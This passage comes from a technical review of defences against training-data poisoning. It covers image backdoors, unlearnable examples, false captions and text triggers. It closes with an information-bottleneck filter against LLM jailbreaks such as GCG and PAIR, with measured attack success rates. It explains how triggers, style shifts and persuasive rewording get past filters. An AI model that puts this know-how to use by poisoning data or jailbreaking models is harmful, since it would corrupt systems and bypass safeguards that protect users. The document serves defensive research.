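| 16/255, 10% | 99.4 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 69.4 | 53.8 |

In the last row, every defence fails more than half the time, even though a perturbation of 16/255 is barely visible. The alternating filter does best, but the team tuned it through an extensive search on the same attack, which a defender who didn't know the attack couldn't do.

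An attacker who knows the network can also succeed more often. When the victim retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-100 images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 98% of the time without a defence. It still succeeded 6% of the time after purification with the energy-based model, 9% with diffusion and 8% with JPEG compression at quality 25.

### Patches, blended pictures and warping

None of these attacks uses a plainly visible trigger. Visible triggers are harder for a purifier to remove because they exceed the small noise limits and may look like part of the scene.

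Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DataElixir*, tested nine backdoor attacks, usually with 10% of the images poisoned. They included the BadNets patch, the blended overlay and WaNet's warping. Their method combines purification with detection:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Send each image through five rounds of adding and removing noise, and keep ten versions from each round.
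3. Let the classifier label all 50 versions. If the label changes as the noise destroys the trigger, the image is suspicious.
4. Find the class in which suspicious images collect, which is probably the attacker's target.
5. Replace the suspicious images in that class with purified versions, and give them new labels.

Attack success after this treatment was low for all three kinds of trigger:

| Dataset | Patch (%) | Blended (%) | Warping (%) |
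|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Faces (LFW) | 0.82 | 0.16 | not tested |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.4%, because most images stay unchanged. On both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the trigger that succeeded most often was one designed to avoid fine texture. It succeeded 4.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on Tiny ImageNet. This fits the calculation above, in which smooth changes survive denoising best.

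These figures reflect relabelling as well as purification. A leftover trigger does little harm if the image has its correct label back, because the image no longer trains the network to associate the trigger with the attacker's class. In a test with the BadNets patch, Zhou and colleagues replaced their method of choosing the purified image with a simpler one, and attack success rose by 97.7 percentage points. Replacing the relabelling step with a simpler one raised it by 62.9 points. Passing images through a diffusion model but keeping the old labels would therefore probably have worked much less well. The method also needs class labels and a diffusion model that hasn't learned the trigger from poisoned data.

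The team checked whether traces of the trigger remained usable. They considered an attacker who sends test images through the same purifier, hoping that a new model has learned whatever the purifier leaves behind. This worked less than 5% of the time for each of the five attacks they tried.

Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023) went further in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, using a very tight bottleneck. Their diffusion model extracts a set of features from the image and draws a new picture guided only by those features, instead of starting from a noisy copy of the image. The new picture shows roughly the same thing, but no pixel has to match. The process takes almost a second per image.

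The new pictures keep their old labels, including the attacker's false ones. To compensate, the team first trains a "teacher" network on the poisoned originals, then trains a student network on the new pictures using both the old labels and the teacher's predictions. If the trigger is gone, the backdoored teacher labels a picture of a dog as a dog.

The tests used 224 × 224 pixel photographs. The first five rows below cover 100 ImageNet classes with 1% of the images poisoned, and the last three cover ImageNette, a set of ten classes, with 10% poisoned. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

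| Trigger | No defence | New pictures only | New pictures and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chequered patch | 99.90 | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| White patch | 95.94 | 62.89 | 0.40 |
| Black patch | 94.40 | 67.84 | 0.67 |
| Blended noise | 91.05 | 16.06 | 4.04 |
| Blended Hello Kitty picture | 79.98 | 1.90 | 84.34 |
| Yellow patch | 99.94 | 96.81 | 1.36 |
| Red patch | 99.86 | 98.87 | 24.14 |
| Blue patch | 99.89 | 98.64 | 97.51 |

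The patches were 9 × 9 pixels, about 0.16% of the picture, yet the new pictures alone often failed to break the backdoor. Struppek and colleagues explain that the diffusion model tends to add similar strikingly coloured patches to its own pictures. It evidently treats the colour as part of the scene. Colour seems to matter more than size, because chequered patches of up to 25 × 25 pixels succeeded at most about 1% of the time under the full method.

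The teacher usually improves a poor result and also raises clean accuracy on the 100 classes from about 53% to 72%. With the Hello Kitty picture, however, it makes the result worse. The team attributes that failure to pink areas and flowers that the diffusion model carried over from the overlay. But the trigger worked only 1.9% of the time on students trained on the same pictures without the teacher. The backdoor must therefore have reached the student largely through the teacher's predictions, perhaps because the teacher still responded to the pink areas.

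Struppek and colleagues expect their method to work better against subtler triggers, because a diffusion model is less likely to reproduce a barely visible pattern. This is plausible, but they tested only visible triggers.

### Disturbing one band of detail

Lee and colleagues tried a much simpler filter, UPure, in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, to which it assigns labels during training. In their CIFAR-10 tests, most of the models had only 100 labelled images. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the 50,000 unlabelled images (100 images) with a fine pattern that repeats across the whole picture. Semi-supervised training routinely blanks out parts of each image, which would destroy a single patch but leaves a repeating pattern recognisable.

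UPure has no learned network. It represents each unlabelled image as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG does, but for the whole image at once. It then adds random noise to the quarter of the coefficients that are finest in both directions, and converts the result back into an image. Lee and colleagues compared this with two other ways of treating the same quarter, using a training algorithm called FixMatch:

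| Treatment of the finest quarter | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.54 | 92.80 | – |
| Set to zero | 0.72 | 90.52 | 33.0 |
| Replace with another image's | 0.00 | 88.86 | 30.7 |
| Add noise | 0.00 | 91.05 | 45.4 |

Setting the coefficients to zero is the simplest kind of rate limit, and it is nearly enough. Adding noise did slightly better, although it is hard to see why. A PSNR of 45.4 dB means a typical change of only 1.4 brightness steps, which is too small to hide a visible pattern. Either the training is very sensitive to slight noise in this band, or the noise used in training was stronger than the PSNR implies.

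The filter also brought attack success to zero for two other training algorithms on CIFAR-10, but for a third, ReMixMatch, it only reduced it from 83.7% to 29.6%. Lee and colleagues suspect this is due to distribution alignment, a step in which ReMixMatch uses a running average of its predictions on unlabelled images to normalise new predictions. A Gaussian blur cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to 1.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 28 points.

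UPure works only on triggers that depend on the disturbed band. A smooth trigger would pass through untouched, and the team didn't test one.

### Which triggers the tests cover

| Poison | Size | Share of images poisoned | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 8/255 or 16/255 over the whole image | 1% or 10% | CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 |
| Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope | faint noise, typically 8/255 or 16/255 | 0.25% to 10% | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
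| Patches | 9 to 25 pixels wide in the 224-pixel photographs | 1% to 10% | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, LFW, two ImageNet subsets |
| Blended pictures or noise | 5% or 10% of the mixture in the ImageNet tests | 1% or 10% | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, LFW, two ImageNet subsets |
| Warping | slight bending of the whole image | 10% | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| Repeating pattern | fine lines or noise over the whole image | 0.15% to 0.5% | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, house numbers (SVHN) |

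There is good evidence that purification works against faint noise (up to 8/255) in about 1% of a small labelled dataset, and JPEG compression often works as well there as a learned filter. For patches and warping, the best results also depend on relabelling images or on a teacher model's predictions. No test used a web-scale dataset, and in every test the attacker added the trigger to a finished photograph.

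## Image poisons carried by content the filter must preserve

A rate limit drops patterns whose energy is too low to justify the bits needed to encode them. Poison can therefore get through by being stronger or by occupying parts of the image that the filter must keep. Published attacks range from faint perturbations with natural-looking shapes, through changes in colour and lighting and real objects in the scene, to ordinary, unaltered photographs with false captions. An image filter has nothing to remove from these photographs.

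### Faint perturbations with natural shapes

Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, hid the outlines of a second picture in each training image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The hidden picture is the same for every image in a class or, in a variant, keeps the same outline but varies in texture. In one example, a classifier trained on such images responds to a faint desk in a photo of a snake. The team expected the perturbation to survive filtering because networks can still recognise natural shapes in blurred, cropped or noisy images.

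The perturbation survives many simple filters. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 reached 10.1% clean accuracy, no better than guessing, and greyscale conversion, median filtering and reduced colour depth raised this to 17.3% at most. But JPEG compression at quality 10 raised accuracy to 84.0%, and the diffusion purifier AVATAR raised it to 87.4%. Networks trained on clean images after the same treatments reached 85.2% and 90.4% respectively, so these two filters undid most of the damage. A natural shape evidently gives little protection when it is this faint. The perturbation also avoids the photo's broad shading to keep the hidden picture out of sight, so it lies in the finer detail that compression removes first.

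A small increase in perturbation energy made two of the defenses much less effective. When Meng and colleagues dropped the strict 8/255 limit, the PSNR between clean and poisoned images fell from 33.6 to 31.8 dB, or about 1.5 times the squared error. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 23.6% after JPEG compression at quality 50, and from 82.2% to 10.0% after adversarial training. But JPEG compression at quality 10 still gave 73.0% accuracy.

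Image size matters too. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, with the limit back in place, JPEG at quality 10 gave only 25.1%, compared with 56.8% for clean images compressed the same way. Against four older attacks, the same compression gave 50% to 54%. The team suggests that larger photos can carry more of the hidden picture, and notes that it had trained its hiding network on this dataset. It tested AVATAR, the diffusion purification method, only on CIFAR-10, so that method's good result comes from very small images.

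Hidden natural shapes harm the classifier only if they predict the label. When the team hid randomly chosen pictures that shared no outline within a class, the classifier still reached 94.4% accuracy. D-VAE's second decoder targets perturbations that predict the label, but the hidden picture adapts to each photo, so a class average may capture only part of it. Tests of orthogonal projection, a defence that removes patterns a linear model could use to separate the classes, give conflicting evidence on this point. Meng and colleagues measured 10.0% accuracy with this defence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who used Deep Hiding as a comparison for their own dual-branch attack, measured 82.7% with ResNet-18 and 17.5% with VGG19.

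Zhu and colleagues took a different route with their attack MI-UE, which makes a network's internal features nearly alike for all images in a class. They derived it from their account of unlearnable examples, in which an effective perturbation lowers the mutual information between the features of clean and poisoned images. Without a defence, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.95%. Orthogonal projection raised it to only 19.3%, but the purifiers did much better:

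| Filter | MI-UE (%) | Clean images (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 81.35 | 82.71 | 1.4 |
| AVATAR | 86.18 | 89.15 | 3.0 |
| D-VAE | 84.86 | 93.29 | 8.4 |

D-VAE neutralises this attack less completely than the other two filters do, but it also damages the pictures less, so its final accuracy is similar. Zhu and colleagues concede that getting past the best defences "remains a challenge" and suggest that this may be an inherent weakness of unlearnable examples.

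### Changes in colour and lighting

The dual-branch attack of Wang, Zhang and colleagues combines faint, fine noise with a small shift in the brightness of the red, green and blue channels. The shift is uniform across each picture and the same for every image in a class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 28.9% after JPEG compression and 57.5% after the diffusion purifier ECLIPSE, the best of the seven defences in the main comparison. With images poisoned by Deep Hiding, accuracy after the same two defences was 81.2% and 87.2%.

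The team also tested the two parts of the perturbation separately:

| Perturbation | JPEG (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Greyscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine noise only | 80.65 | 77.50 | 9.82 |
| Colour shift only | 31.93 | 28.96 | 64.44 |
| Both | 31.18 | 24.41 | 11.85 |

The colour shift accounts for nearly all the resistance to JPEG compression, because compressors preserve broad variation in brightness and tint. Converting the image to greyscale removes some of the shift but leaves the fine noise.

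D-VAE might also have trouble here, because its first decoder would probably reproduce the shift and leave little of it for the second decoder to learn. D-VAE solved a similar problem with LSP's smooth blocks by using a low first target, but that may not work for a uniform shift, which is even smoother.

A defender who suspects a colour shift can easily remove it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues normalised the colour channels of each image separately and then applied JPEG, which raised accuracy to 68.0%. The same treatment gave about 80% against older attacks. Normalisation discards only the few numbers per image that encode the colour shift, whereas a general limit on information discards other content first.

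Removing all broad shading is less promising. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, networks trained on just the fine detail in images reached 90.4% accuracy with clean data, but only 14.1% with EM noise and 23.9% with LSP, even though LSP consists of smooth blocks. The edges of the blocks probably contain enough fine detail to identify the class.

On the ImageNet subset, JPEG compression raised accuracy under the dual-branch attack from 6.8% without a defence to only 7.9%. The best of five defences, which alters the images heavily during training, reached 49.2%.

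Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied another kind of filter, the early layers of a network already trained on other photographs. It is common to freeze these layers and train the rest of the network on new data. Doing so raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with EM noise from 18.5% to 65.2%. The frozen layers respond mainly to the broad structure that dominates natural photographs, while the noise has relatively more of its energy in finer detail. In the early layers, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

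The team then made perturbations that affect early features much as natural variation between photographs does. With the same frozen layers, accuracy was 33.0%, so these perturbations got past the layers much better. Stricter layers still helped in networks first trained on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 38.3% with ordinary frozen layers to 47.2% with layers trained to be more selective about image content, and to 55.3% at the strictest setting. The team didn't test any purifiers, so this is only indirect evidence about compression, but it supports the idea that perturbations are harder to filter out the more they resemble ordinary image variation.

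Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, go further by altering an image's content instead of its pixels. Their perturbations look like gentler lighting, a different tone or an added smile. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image's overall content as 512 numbers and its local texture as a separate code, and they change only the 512 numbers. They report that their poison withstands adversarial training, greyscale conversion and purification better than earlier attacks do. A tight bottleneck is poorly suited to removing this kind of poison, because it is designed to keep a compact description of the content. To remove an added smile, the filter would have to redraw smiling faces as neutral ones, including those of people who really were smiling.

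### Triggers that were in the scene

Backdoor triggers can also be real objects. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. Its 3,205 photos show ten volunteers, some with the objects and some without. The objects were physically present when the photos were taken, so there is no editing for a filter to find.

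An attacker may be able to poison a model by relabelling existing photographs instead of taking new ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that public photo collections contain objects that can act as triggers, and that models trained on relabelled pictures of these objects responded to them.

A compressor can remove such an object if it is small or rare enough, but it also removes legitimate details of the same size. Leaving out a pair of sunglasses causes the same squared error whether the portrait's label is true or false, so an image filter that doesn't use labels has no basis for treating poisoned portraits differently from correctly labeled ones.

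Filters trained on clean photographs, such as PureGen and AVATAR, don't solve this. They remove patterns that are rare in clean photographs, and sunglasses are common. Trusted labels would be more useful than trusted pictures, because the attack lies in the link between the object and the label.

### When a poisoned dataset could have arisen honestly

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this difficulty is fundamental. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics. In that field, an attacker supplies a minority of the data, and guarantees depend on knowing something about the distribution of the rest, for instance that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger can't be distinguished from any other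 feature of the data.

In one example, researchers added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Each altered picture still shows a cat and is labeled "cat", and a collection of cats in hats could exist without any attack. But a classifier trained on these pictures tends to call other things cats when they have a hat on.

In the second example, the training data is unaltered. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball". This is a backdoor by most definitions, yet it comes from genuine photographs with correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier research on CIFAR-10 which found that adding antlers to images of other classes makes a classifier more likely to label them as deer.

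A photographer who happened to take many pictures of cats in hats and an attacker who added the hats could produce exactly the same files. A purifier that works only from the dataset receives identical input in both cases, so it has to treat them the same way. If it removes the hats in the attacker's case, it also removes them in the photographer's, along with anything a model could legitimately have learned from them. Adding randomness to the purifier doesn't help, because its outputs would still have the same distribution in both cases.

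How much is lost in the honest case depends on the feature. A cat classifier can do without hats, and removing them may even make it more reliable. Removing tennis balls would make the class "tennis ball" impossible to learn. The pixels alone don't reveal which features matter, so somebody has to decide what the model is for. The decision also depends on how likely an attack is. If p is the probability that a feature is an attacker's work, removing it makes sense when

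p × harm from the backdoor > (1 − p) × loss from removing an honest feature

The dataset cannot provide p if both histories would have produced the same dataset. Outside information might provide it, such as a record of where each picture came from or a check that a file hasn't changed since someone first listed it.

This doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. A bright square in the same corner of 500 unrelated photos is hard to explain honestly. The argument means that a defence always depends on an assumption, and that an attack which violates the assumption can get through. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

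- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside a trained network.
- The trigger has a particular size, shape or strength.
- Poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones.
- The features a model needs each appear in more examples than an attacker could poison.

Each of these assumptions can fail. A hat used as a trigger, for instance, violates the assumption that a trigger has a small norm. A rate-limited autoencoder depends on a similar assumption, which is reasonable for faint noise but not for a hat.

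### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues offer an assumption of their own: a successful trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they start with g(k), the average score that a model gives to the labels of examples containing a feature, when exactly k other examples with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

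s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A picture of a rare dog breed can have high strength because a few more examples quickly improve recognition of that breed. One more picture containing grass changes very little.

The assumption follows partly from the purpose of a backdoor. Without poisoned examples, a model shouldn't respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. With all of them, it should respond almost every time, so g is high at the end and must rise steeply somewhere in between. The team argues that if a feature that occurs naturally in the data were stronger still, it would make an even better backdoor, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the attacker's backdoor instead.

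To measure how strong a feature is, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From the results, they estimated how much each training image raises or lowers the score of every other image. Images that contain a strong feature raise each other's scores, so the method searches for groups with large mutual effects. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they ran an approximate search many times, removed the 10% of images that turned up most often, and trained a new network on the rest.

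The method worked in all eight test setups, which used standard backdoor attacks with either false or correct labels and poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the images. Before the defence, accuracy on test images containing the trigger was between 10.7% and 75.6%. Afterwards it was between 83.1% and 85.1%, close to the accuracy on images without it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

An older defence called inverse self-paced learning did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight setups. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model with clean ones, an assumption that clean-label attacks can violate. In the setup with 10% of the images poisoned and their labels left correct, it reached only 71.3% on images with the trigger, compared with 84.7% for the strongest-feature method.

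One setup also exposed a weakness in the new assumption. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, or 2,500 images, so a random half contained about 1,250. That was enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The team fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several subset sizes.

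The method removes 10% of the images even when there has been no attack. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature might be an unusual breed or a deer's antlers, and the method would remove those pictures first. The team accepts this as a consequence of its definition. The tests used standard attacks, so they don't show how the method would handle the team's own example of cats in hats. Training 100,000 networks would also be too expensive for a web-scale model.

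This approach uses feature strength, which depends on how pictures and labels together change a trained model. An image compressor lacks this information because it only compares pictures with each other. The two could still be combined, with a detector selecting suspicious pictures and a purifier or relabelling step repairing them instead of discarding them. DataElixir, described earlier, does something similar with a different detector.

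Any such repair needs testing with more than the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied defences that repair networks after training. Even when a repair reduced the original trigger's success to chance, other patterns still activated the same backdoor more than 90% of the time.

### Clean pictures with false captions

The poison can also be in the pairing of a picture with its label or caption. If somebody captions an ordinary photo of a dog "cat", the photo itself contains no error. The image filters described so far pass labels and captions through unchanged, so even a perfect reconstruction of the photo keeps the wrong caption.

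The web-scale attack by Carlini and colleagues paired a picture with captions that belonged to other images. The picture itself can be ordinary, so compressing it wouldn't have corrected the captions.

An image filter is still useful when a false label comes with a trigger. If it removes the trigger, the poisoned examples become ordinary mislabelled pictures with no feature in common, and a network can tolerate a small share of those. Without a trigger, the attack consists only of the false pairing. Relabelling, as in DataElixir, can help in that case, but it needs a classifier with a fixed list of classes, which free-form captions don't have.

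Artists use Nightshade to add a perturbation to their images. People still see the subject named in the caption, but a text-to-image model trained on the image learns features of something else. In principle, a purifier can remove the perturbation so that the model learns features that match the caption. It can't do this for an unaltered image of a dog captioned "cat", because there is no perturbation to remove.

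Tests on text-to-image models suggest that such perturbations can be difficult to remove. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) describes perturbations meant to stop people from adapting a text-to-image model to somebody's pictures. They alter an image's compressed code but change no pixel by more than 10/255. The paper reports that they resist diffusion purification, tested with 10 to 250 steps, better than earlier methods do. Because the perturbations are made in a compressed code, another compressor may well keep them.

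Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their dual-branch perturbation on a model that matches pictures with captions, using Flickr8K, a small set of captioned photographs. The median rank measures how far down the model's list the right match typically appears, so lower is better.

| Training data | Right caption for a picture | Right picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58 | 60 |
| Perturbed | 116 | 83 |
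| Perturbed, then JPEG | 114 | 99 |

In this test, where all the captions were true, JPEG compression barely helped in one direction and made matters worse in the other. Even after clean training, the model placed the right caption in its top ten for only 22.7% of pictures, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

### Compressing picture and caption together

A compressor that handled both picture and caption could notice when they don't match. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common subjects and each caption names one. In 99% of cases the caption is right, and in the other 1% it names one of the nine wrong subjects at random. A decoder that already has the picture can guess the caption, so a right caption costs only

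−log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.014 bits

and a wrong one costs

−log₂(0.01 / 9) ≈ 9.8 bits

Under a tight bit limit, the compressor can save space by not recording exceptions to the usual pairing of pictures and captions. The decoder then gives each picture its usual caption, which corrects the false ones. It could instead keep a false caption and redraw the picture to match, which would also make the pair consistent but would add an invented picture to the dataset.

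The saving depends on the errors being random. If every picture with sunglasses has the caption "dog", the caption is fully predictable once the code records the sunglasses. Keeping the caption then takes no extra bits, so correcting it would save nothing. A label-based bottleneck has the same problem with a trigger, because a reliable false link takes few bits to store. Wang, Ni and colleagues mention an attack called *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, which places related poison in both the picture and the text. A joint code could store the two parts together.

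Joint compression would also protect rare subjects much less well than common ones, unless it could draw on captions from a trusted source. Suppose a dataset has 50 correctly captioned pictures of a little-known bird, and an attacker adds 60 similar pictures that all give the same wrong name. A compressor that keeps only the most common caption would put the wrong name on all 110 pictures. To do the same to a bird with 100,000 correctly captioned pictures, the attacker would need to add more than 100,000 false ones.

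A tight joint compressor would also damage honest captions. Real captions often contain details that nobody could guess from the picture, such as a person's name, the year or the village where it was taken. These details take many bits to encode, for the same reason that a false caption does. Given a family photo captioned "Anna in Bergen, 1987", the compressor might keep "a woman by the sea" and lose the name, place and year.

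## Text and the rewriting of documents

Names, dates and claims make up much of an ordinary web page, so a tight compressor would damage documents the same way it damages captions. Image filters are possible because shifting a pixel by 8 brightness steps leaves a photo looking the same, and squared error counts the shift as small. Text lacks this property. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between two tokens. The tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so if "cat" is token 5,000 and "tax" is token 5,001, their squared difference of 1 has no meaning. Changing one word can also reverse what a sentence means. For example, "the drug is now safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" differ by a single letter.

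### Measuring damage to a text

A text filter still needs a distortion measure, and the choice determines what it can throw away.

| Distortion measure | What a filter could discard | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong tokens | Random strings, but also surnames, doses and dates | Common wording, including any slant in it |
| Distance between embeddings | Whatever the embedding network records weakly | The general topic |
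| Judged equivalence of meaning | Word choice, word order, perhaps tone | Claims, whether true or false |

The simplest distortion measure is the number of wrong tokens. Every error adds the same amount to the distortion, but tokens differ in how many bits they take to store. A token that a language model predicts with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. Under a tight limit on bits, a compressor saves the most by dropping the least predictable tokens and letting the decoder guess them. It would drop a random trigger string early, along with phone numbers and the names of little-known people.

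An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a sentence, so that similar sentences lie close together. Squared error can again be used on these numbers, but the result depends on how well the network represents meaning. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" may have close embeddings because they share nearly all their words, even though their meanings are opposite.

Automatic similarity scores can also disagree with human readers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compares automatic scores with human judgments on film reviews containing backdoor triggers. One older attack inserts the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" into a review. Another forces the review into a fixed sentence structure, which turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there." The paper's own attack changes only one feature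 of the style, such as how casual the language is.

| Trigger | Automatic similarity score | Human readers missed it (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.939 | 22.1 | 95.7 |
| Sentence structure | 0.911 | 37.9 | 80.6 |
| Casual tone | 0.906 | 64.3 | 97.3 |

The automatic score was highest for the inserted sentence, which readers spotted most often, and lowest for the casual tone, which they spotted least. A filter that used this score as its distortion measure would rate a stray sentence as less damaging than a natural rewording.

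Judged equivalence of meaning avoids some of these problems. A person or a language model decides whether two texts make the same claims, and the filter may change any of the words as long as the claims stay the same. This could remove nonsense strings and triggers based on sentence structure. It can't remove a false claim, because the claim is part of the meaning. The filter may also change the slant of an article if the judge accepts "firm" and "stubborn" as equivalent descriptions of a politician, but it has no particular reason to.

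### How many bits a trigger takes

Suppose a trigger consists of ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Storing it takes

10 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 156 bits

If ordinary text takes about 3 bits per token under a good language model, a 500-token document takes 1,500 bits. The trigger adds 2% to the document's length and 10% to its bits. A compressor would save many bits by leaving the trigger out, and a detector that looks for improbable text would find it easily.

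A slant in tone is much cheaper. Suppose that one token in 20 is a choice between a kinder and a harsher word for the same thing. Neutral writers choose the kinder word half the time, and a slanted writer chooses it 70% of the time. The KL divergence between the two habits is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.119 bits

per choice. That is about 0.006 bits per token, or 3 bits over the whole document.

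These 3 bits also measure how much evidence a document gives a detector that already knows which words to watch. They typically multiply the odds that the document is slanted by about eight. If 1% of documents are slanted, the odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%, so most of the documents the detector flagged would not be slanted. Some of the slanted ones could also come from authors who honestly hold that view, the same difficulty as in the cats-in-hats example. But training on 1,000 slanted documents exposes a model to 25,000 of these choices, which together carry about 3,000 bits of evidence, so a slant can be easy to learn from many documents even when it is nearly undetectable in any one.

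The figure of 156 bits is for a compressor that was not trained on the trigger. An autoencoder trained on the poisoned corpus could learn the string once and then use a short flag for it. If 250 documents in a million contain the string (250 is roughly the number that other researchers found can plant a backdoor), the flag takes log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12 bits in each of them, plus about 9 bits to mark the position, for a total of about 21 bits instead of 156. A defender can avoid this by using a language model trained on trusted text, which would assign the string a low probability every time.

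### Existing defences for text

A text autoencoder would work much like the image version, with a language model as the decoder. The decoder predicts each token from the code and from the tokens before it, and log loss replaces squared error:

distortion = −Σ log₂ p(token | code, earlier tokens)

When the code is too small to describe the document fully, the decoder fills in whatever usually comes next, so it replaces unusual claims, whether poisoned or correct, with common ones. Text VAEs also have a well-known problem called posterior collapse. A strong decoder can predict many tokens from the earlier ones alone, so training may leave the code nearly empty. The output is then fluent but has little to do with the document.

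Most defences that researchers have tested on text use other methods. ONION, for example, uses a language model to score a sentence with and without each word, and deletes any word whose absence makes the rest much more probable. This suits triggers like "cf" or "bb" in the middle of a normal sentence, but not a trigger based on style, where every word fits. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes ONION as a defence for use after training, when it cleans prompts. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also describes it as a way of filtering datasets, and calls it ineffective against backdoors in models that write code. One likely reason is that programs are full of odd names, so an unused variable or a function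 called "foo" doesn't stand out.

Repetition offers another clue. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, argue that a backdoor needs some element that recurs across the poisoned examples, which may be a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style. Their defence works on the training data:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data.
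2. List the elements that recur often.
3. Add each element to examples that lack it, and check whether the classifier switches to one particular label.
4. If it does, delete every training example that contains the element.
5. Train a new classifier on what remains.

On three datasets, the method cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 8.34 and lowered accuracy by 0.85%. A compressor treats the same clue in the opposite way, because a recurring string takes little space to store. The third step needs a fixed list of labels, and the method deletes examples instead of rewriting them.

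### A bottleneck for prompts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, applied an information bottleneck directly to text. Their filter, IBProtector, protects chatbots from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The objective is

minimise α × I(X;X_sub) − I(Y;X_sub)

X is the prompt, X_sub is the part that gets through, and Y is the response the defender wants, such as a refusal. The weight α sets how much the information counts.

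A small language model gives each token a probability π of getting through, and the filter replaces the other tokens with full stops. For each token, the information term becomes

π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r))

With the usual setting, r = 0.5, this penalty is zero when the token has a 50% chance of being kept, and 1 bit when the filter always keeps or always drops it. A VAE similarly penalizes certainty but not noise. Liu and colleagues chose this form partly because limiting the mutual information directly can favour filler words such as "the", which carry little information, over the words that matter.

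The filter was tested on two kinds of jailbreak. GCG adds a string of odd tokens to the request, while PAIR rewords the request in persuasive language.

| Model | Attack | No defence (%) | IBProtector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 82.5 | 1.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | PAIR | 87.5 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GCG | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | PAIR | 67.5 | 16.7 |

The persuasive wording got through far more often than the odd strings, as expected from the bit counts. The filter did little harm to ordinary use. Vicuna answered 96.5% of harmless trivia questions with it, compared with 97.8% without it. A rival defence, which uses a language model to summarise or otherwise transform the prompt, did about as well on Vicuna, but on LLaMA-2 PAIR still succeeded against it 40.8% of the time. When the attacker could revise each prompt for up to 20 rounds with IBProtector in place, PAIR succeeded on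 Vicuna in 52% of cases, compared with 92% without a defence.

None of this work cleans a training set. IBProtector learns what to keep from pairs of prompts and desired responses, and a web page has no desired response. The text it outputs also has many gaps, which matter little in a prompt but would make it poor training data.

### Limiting what the model learns

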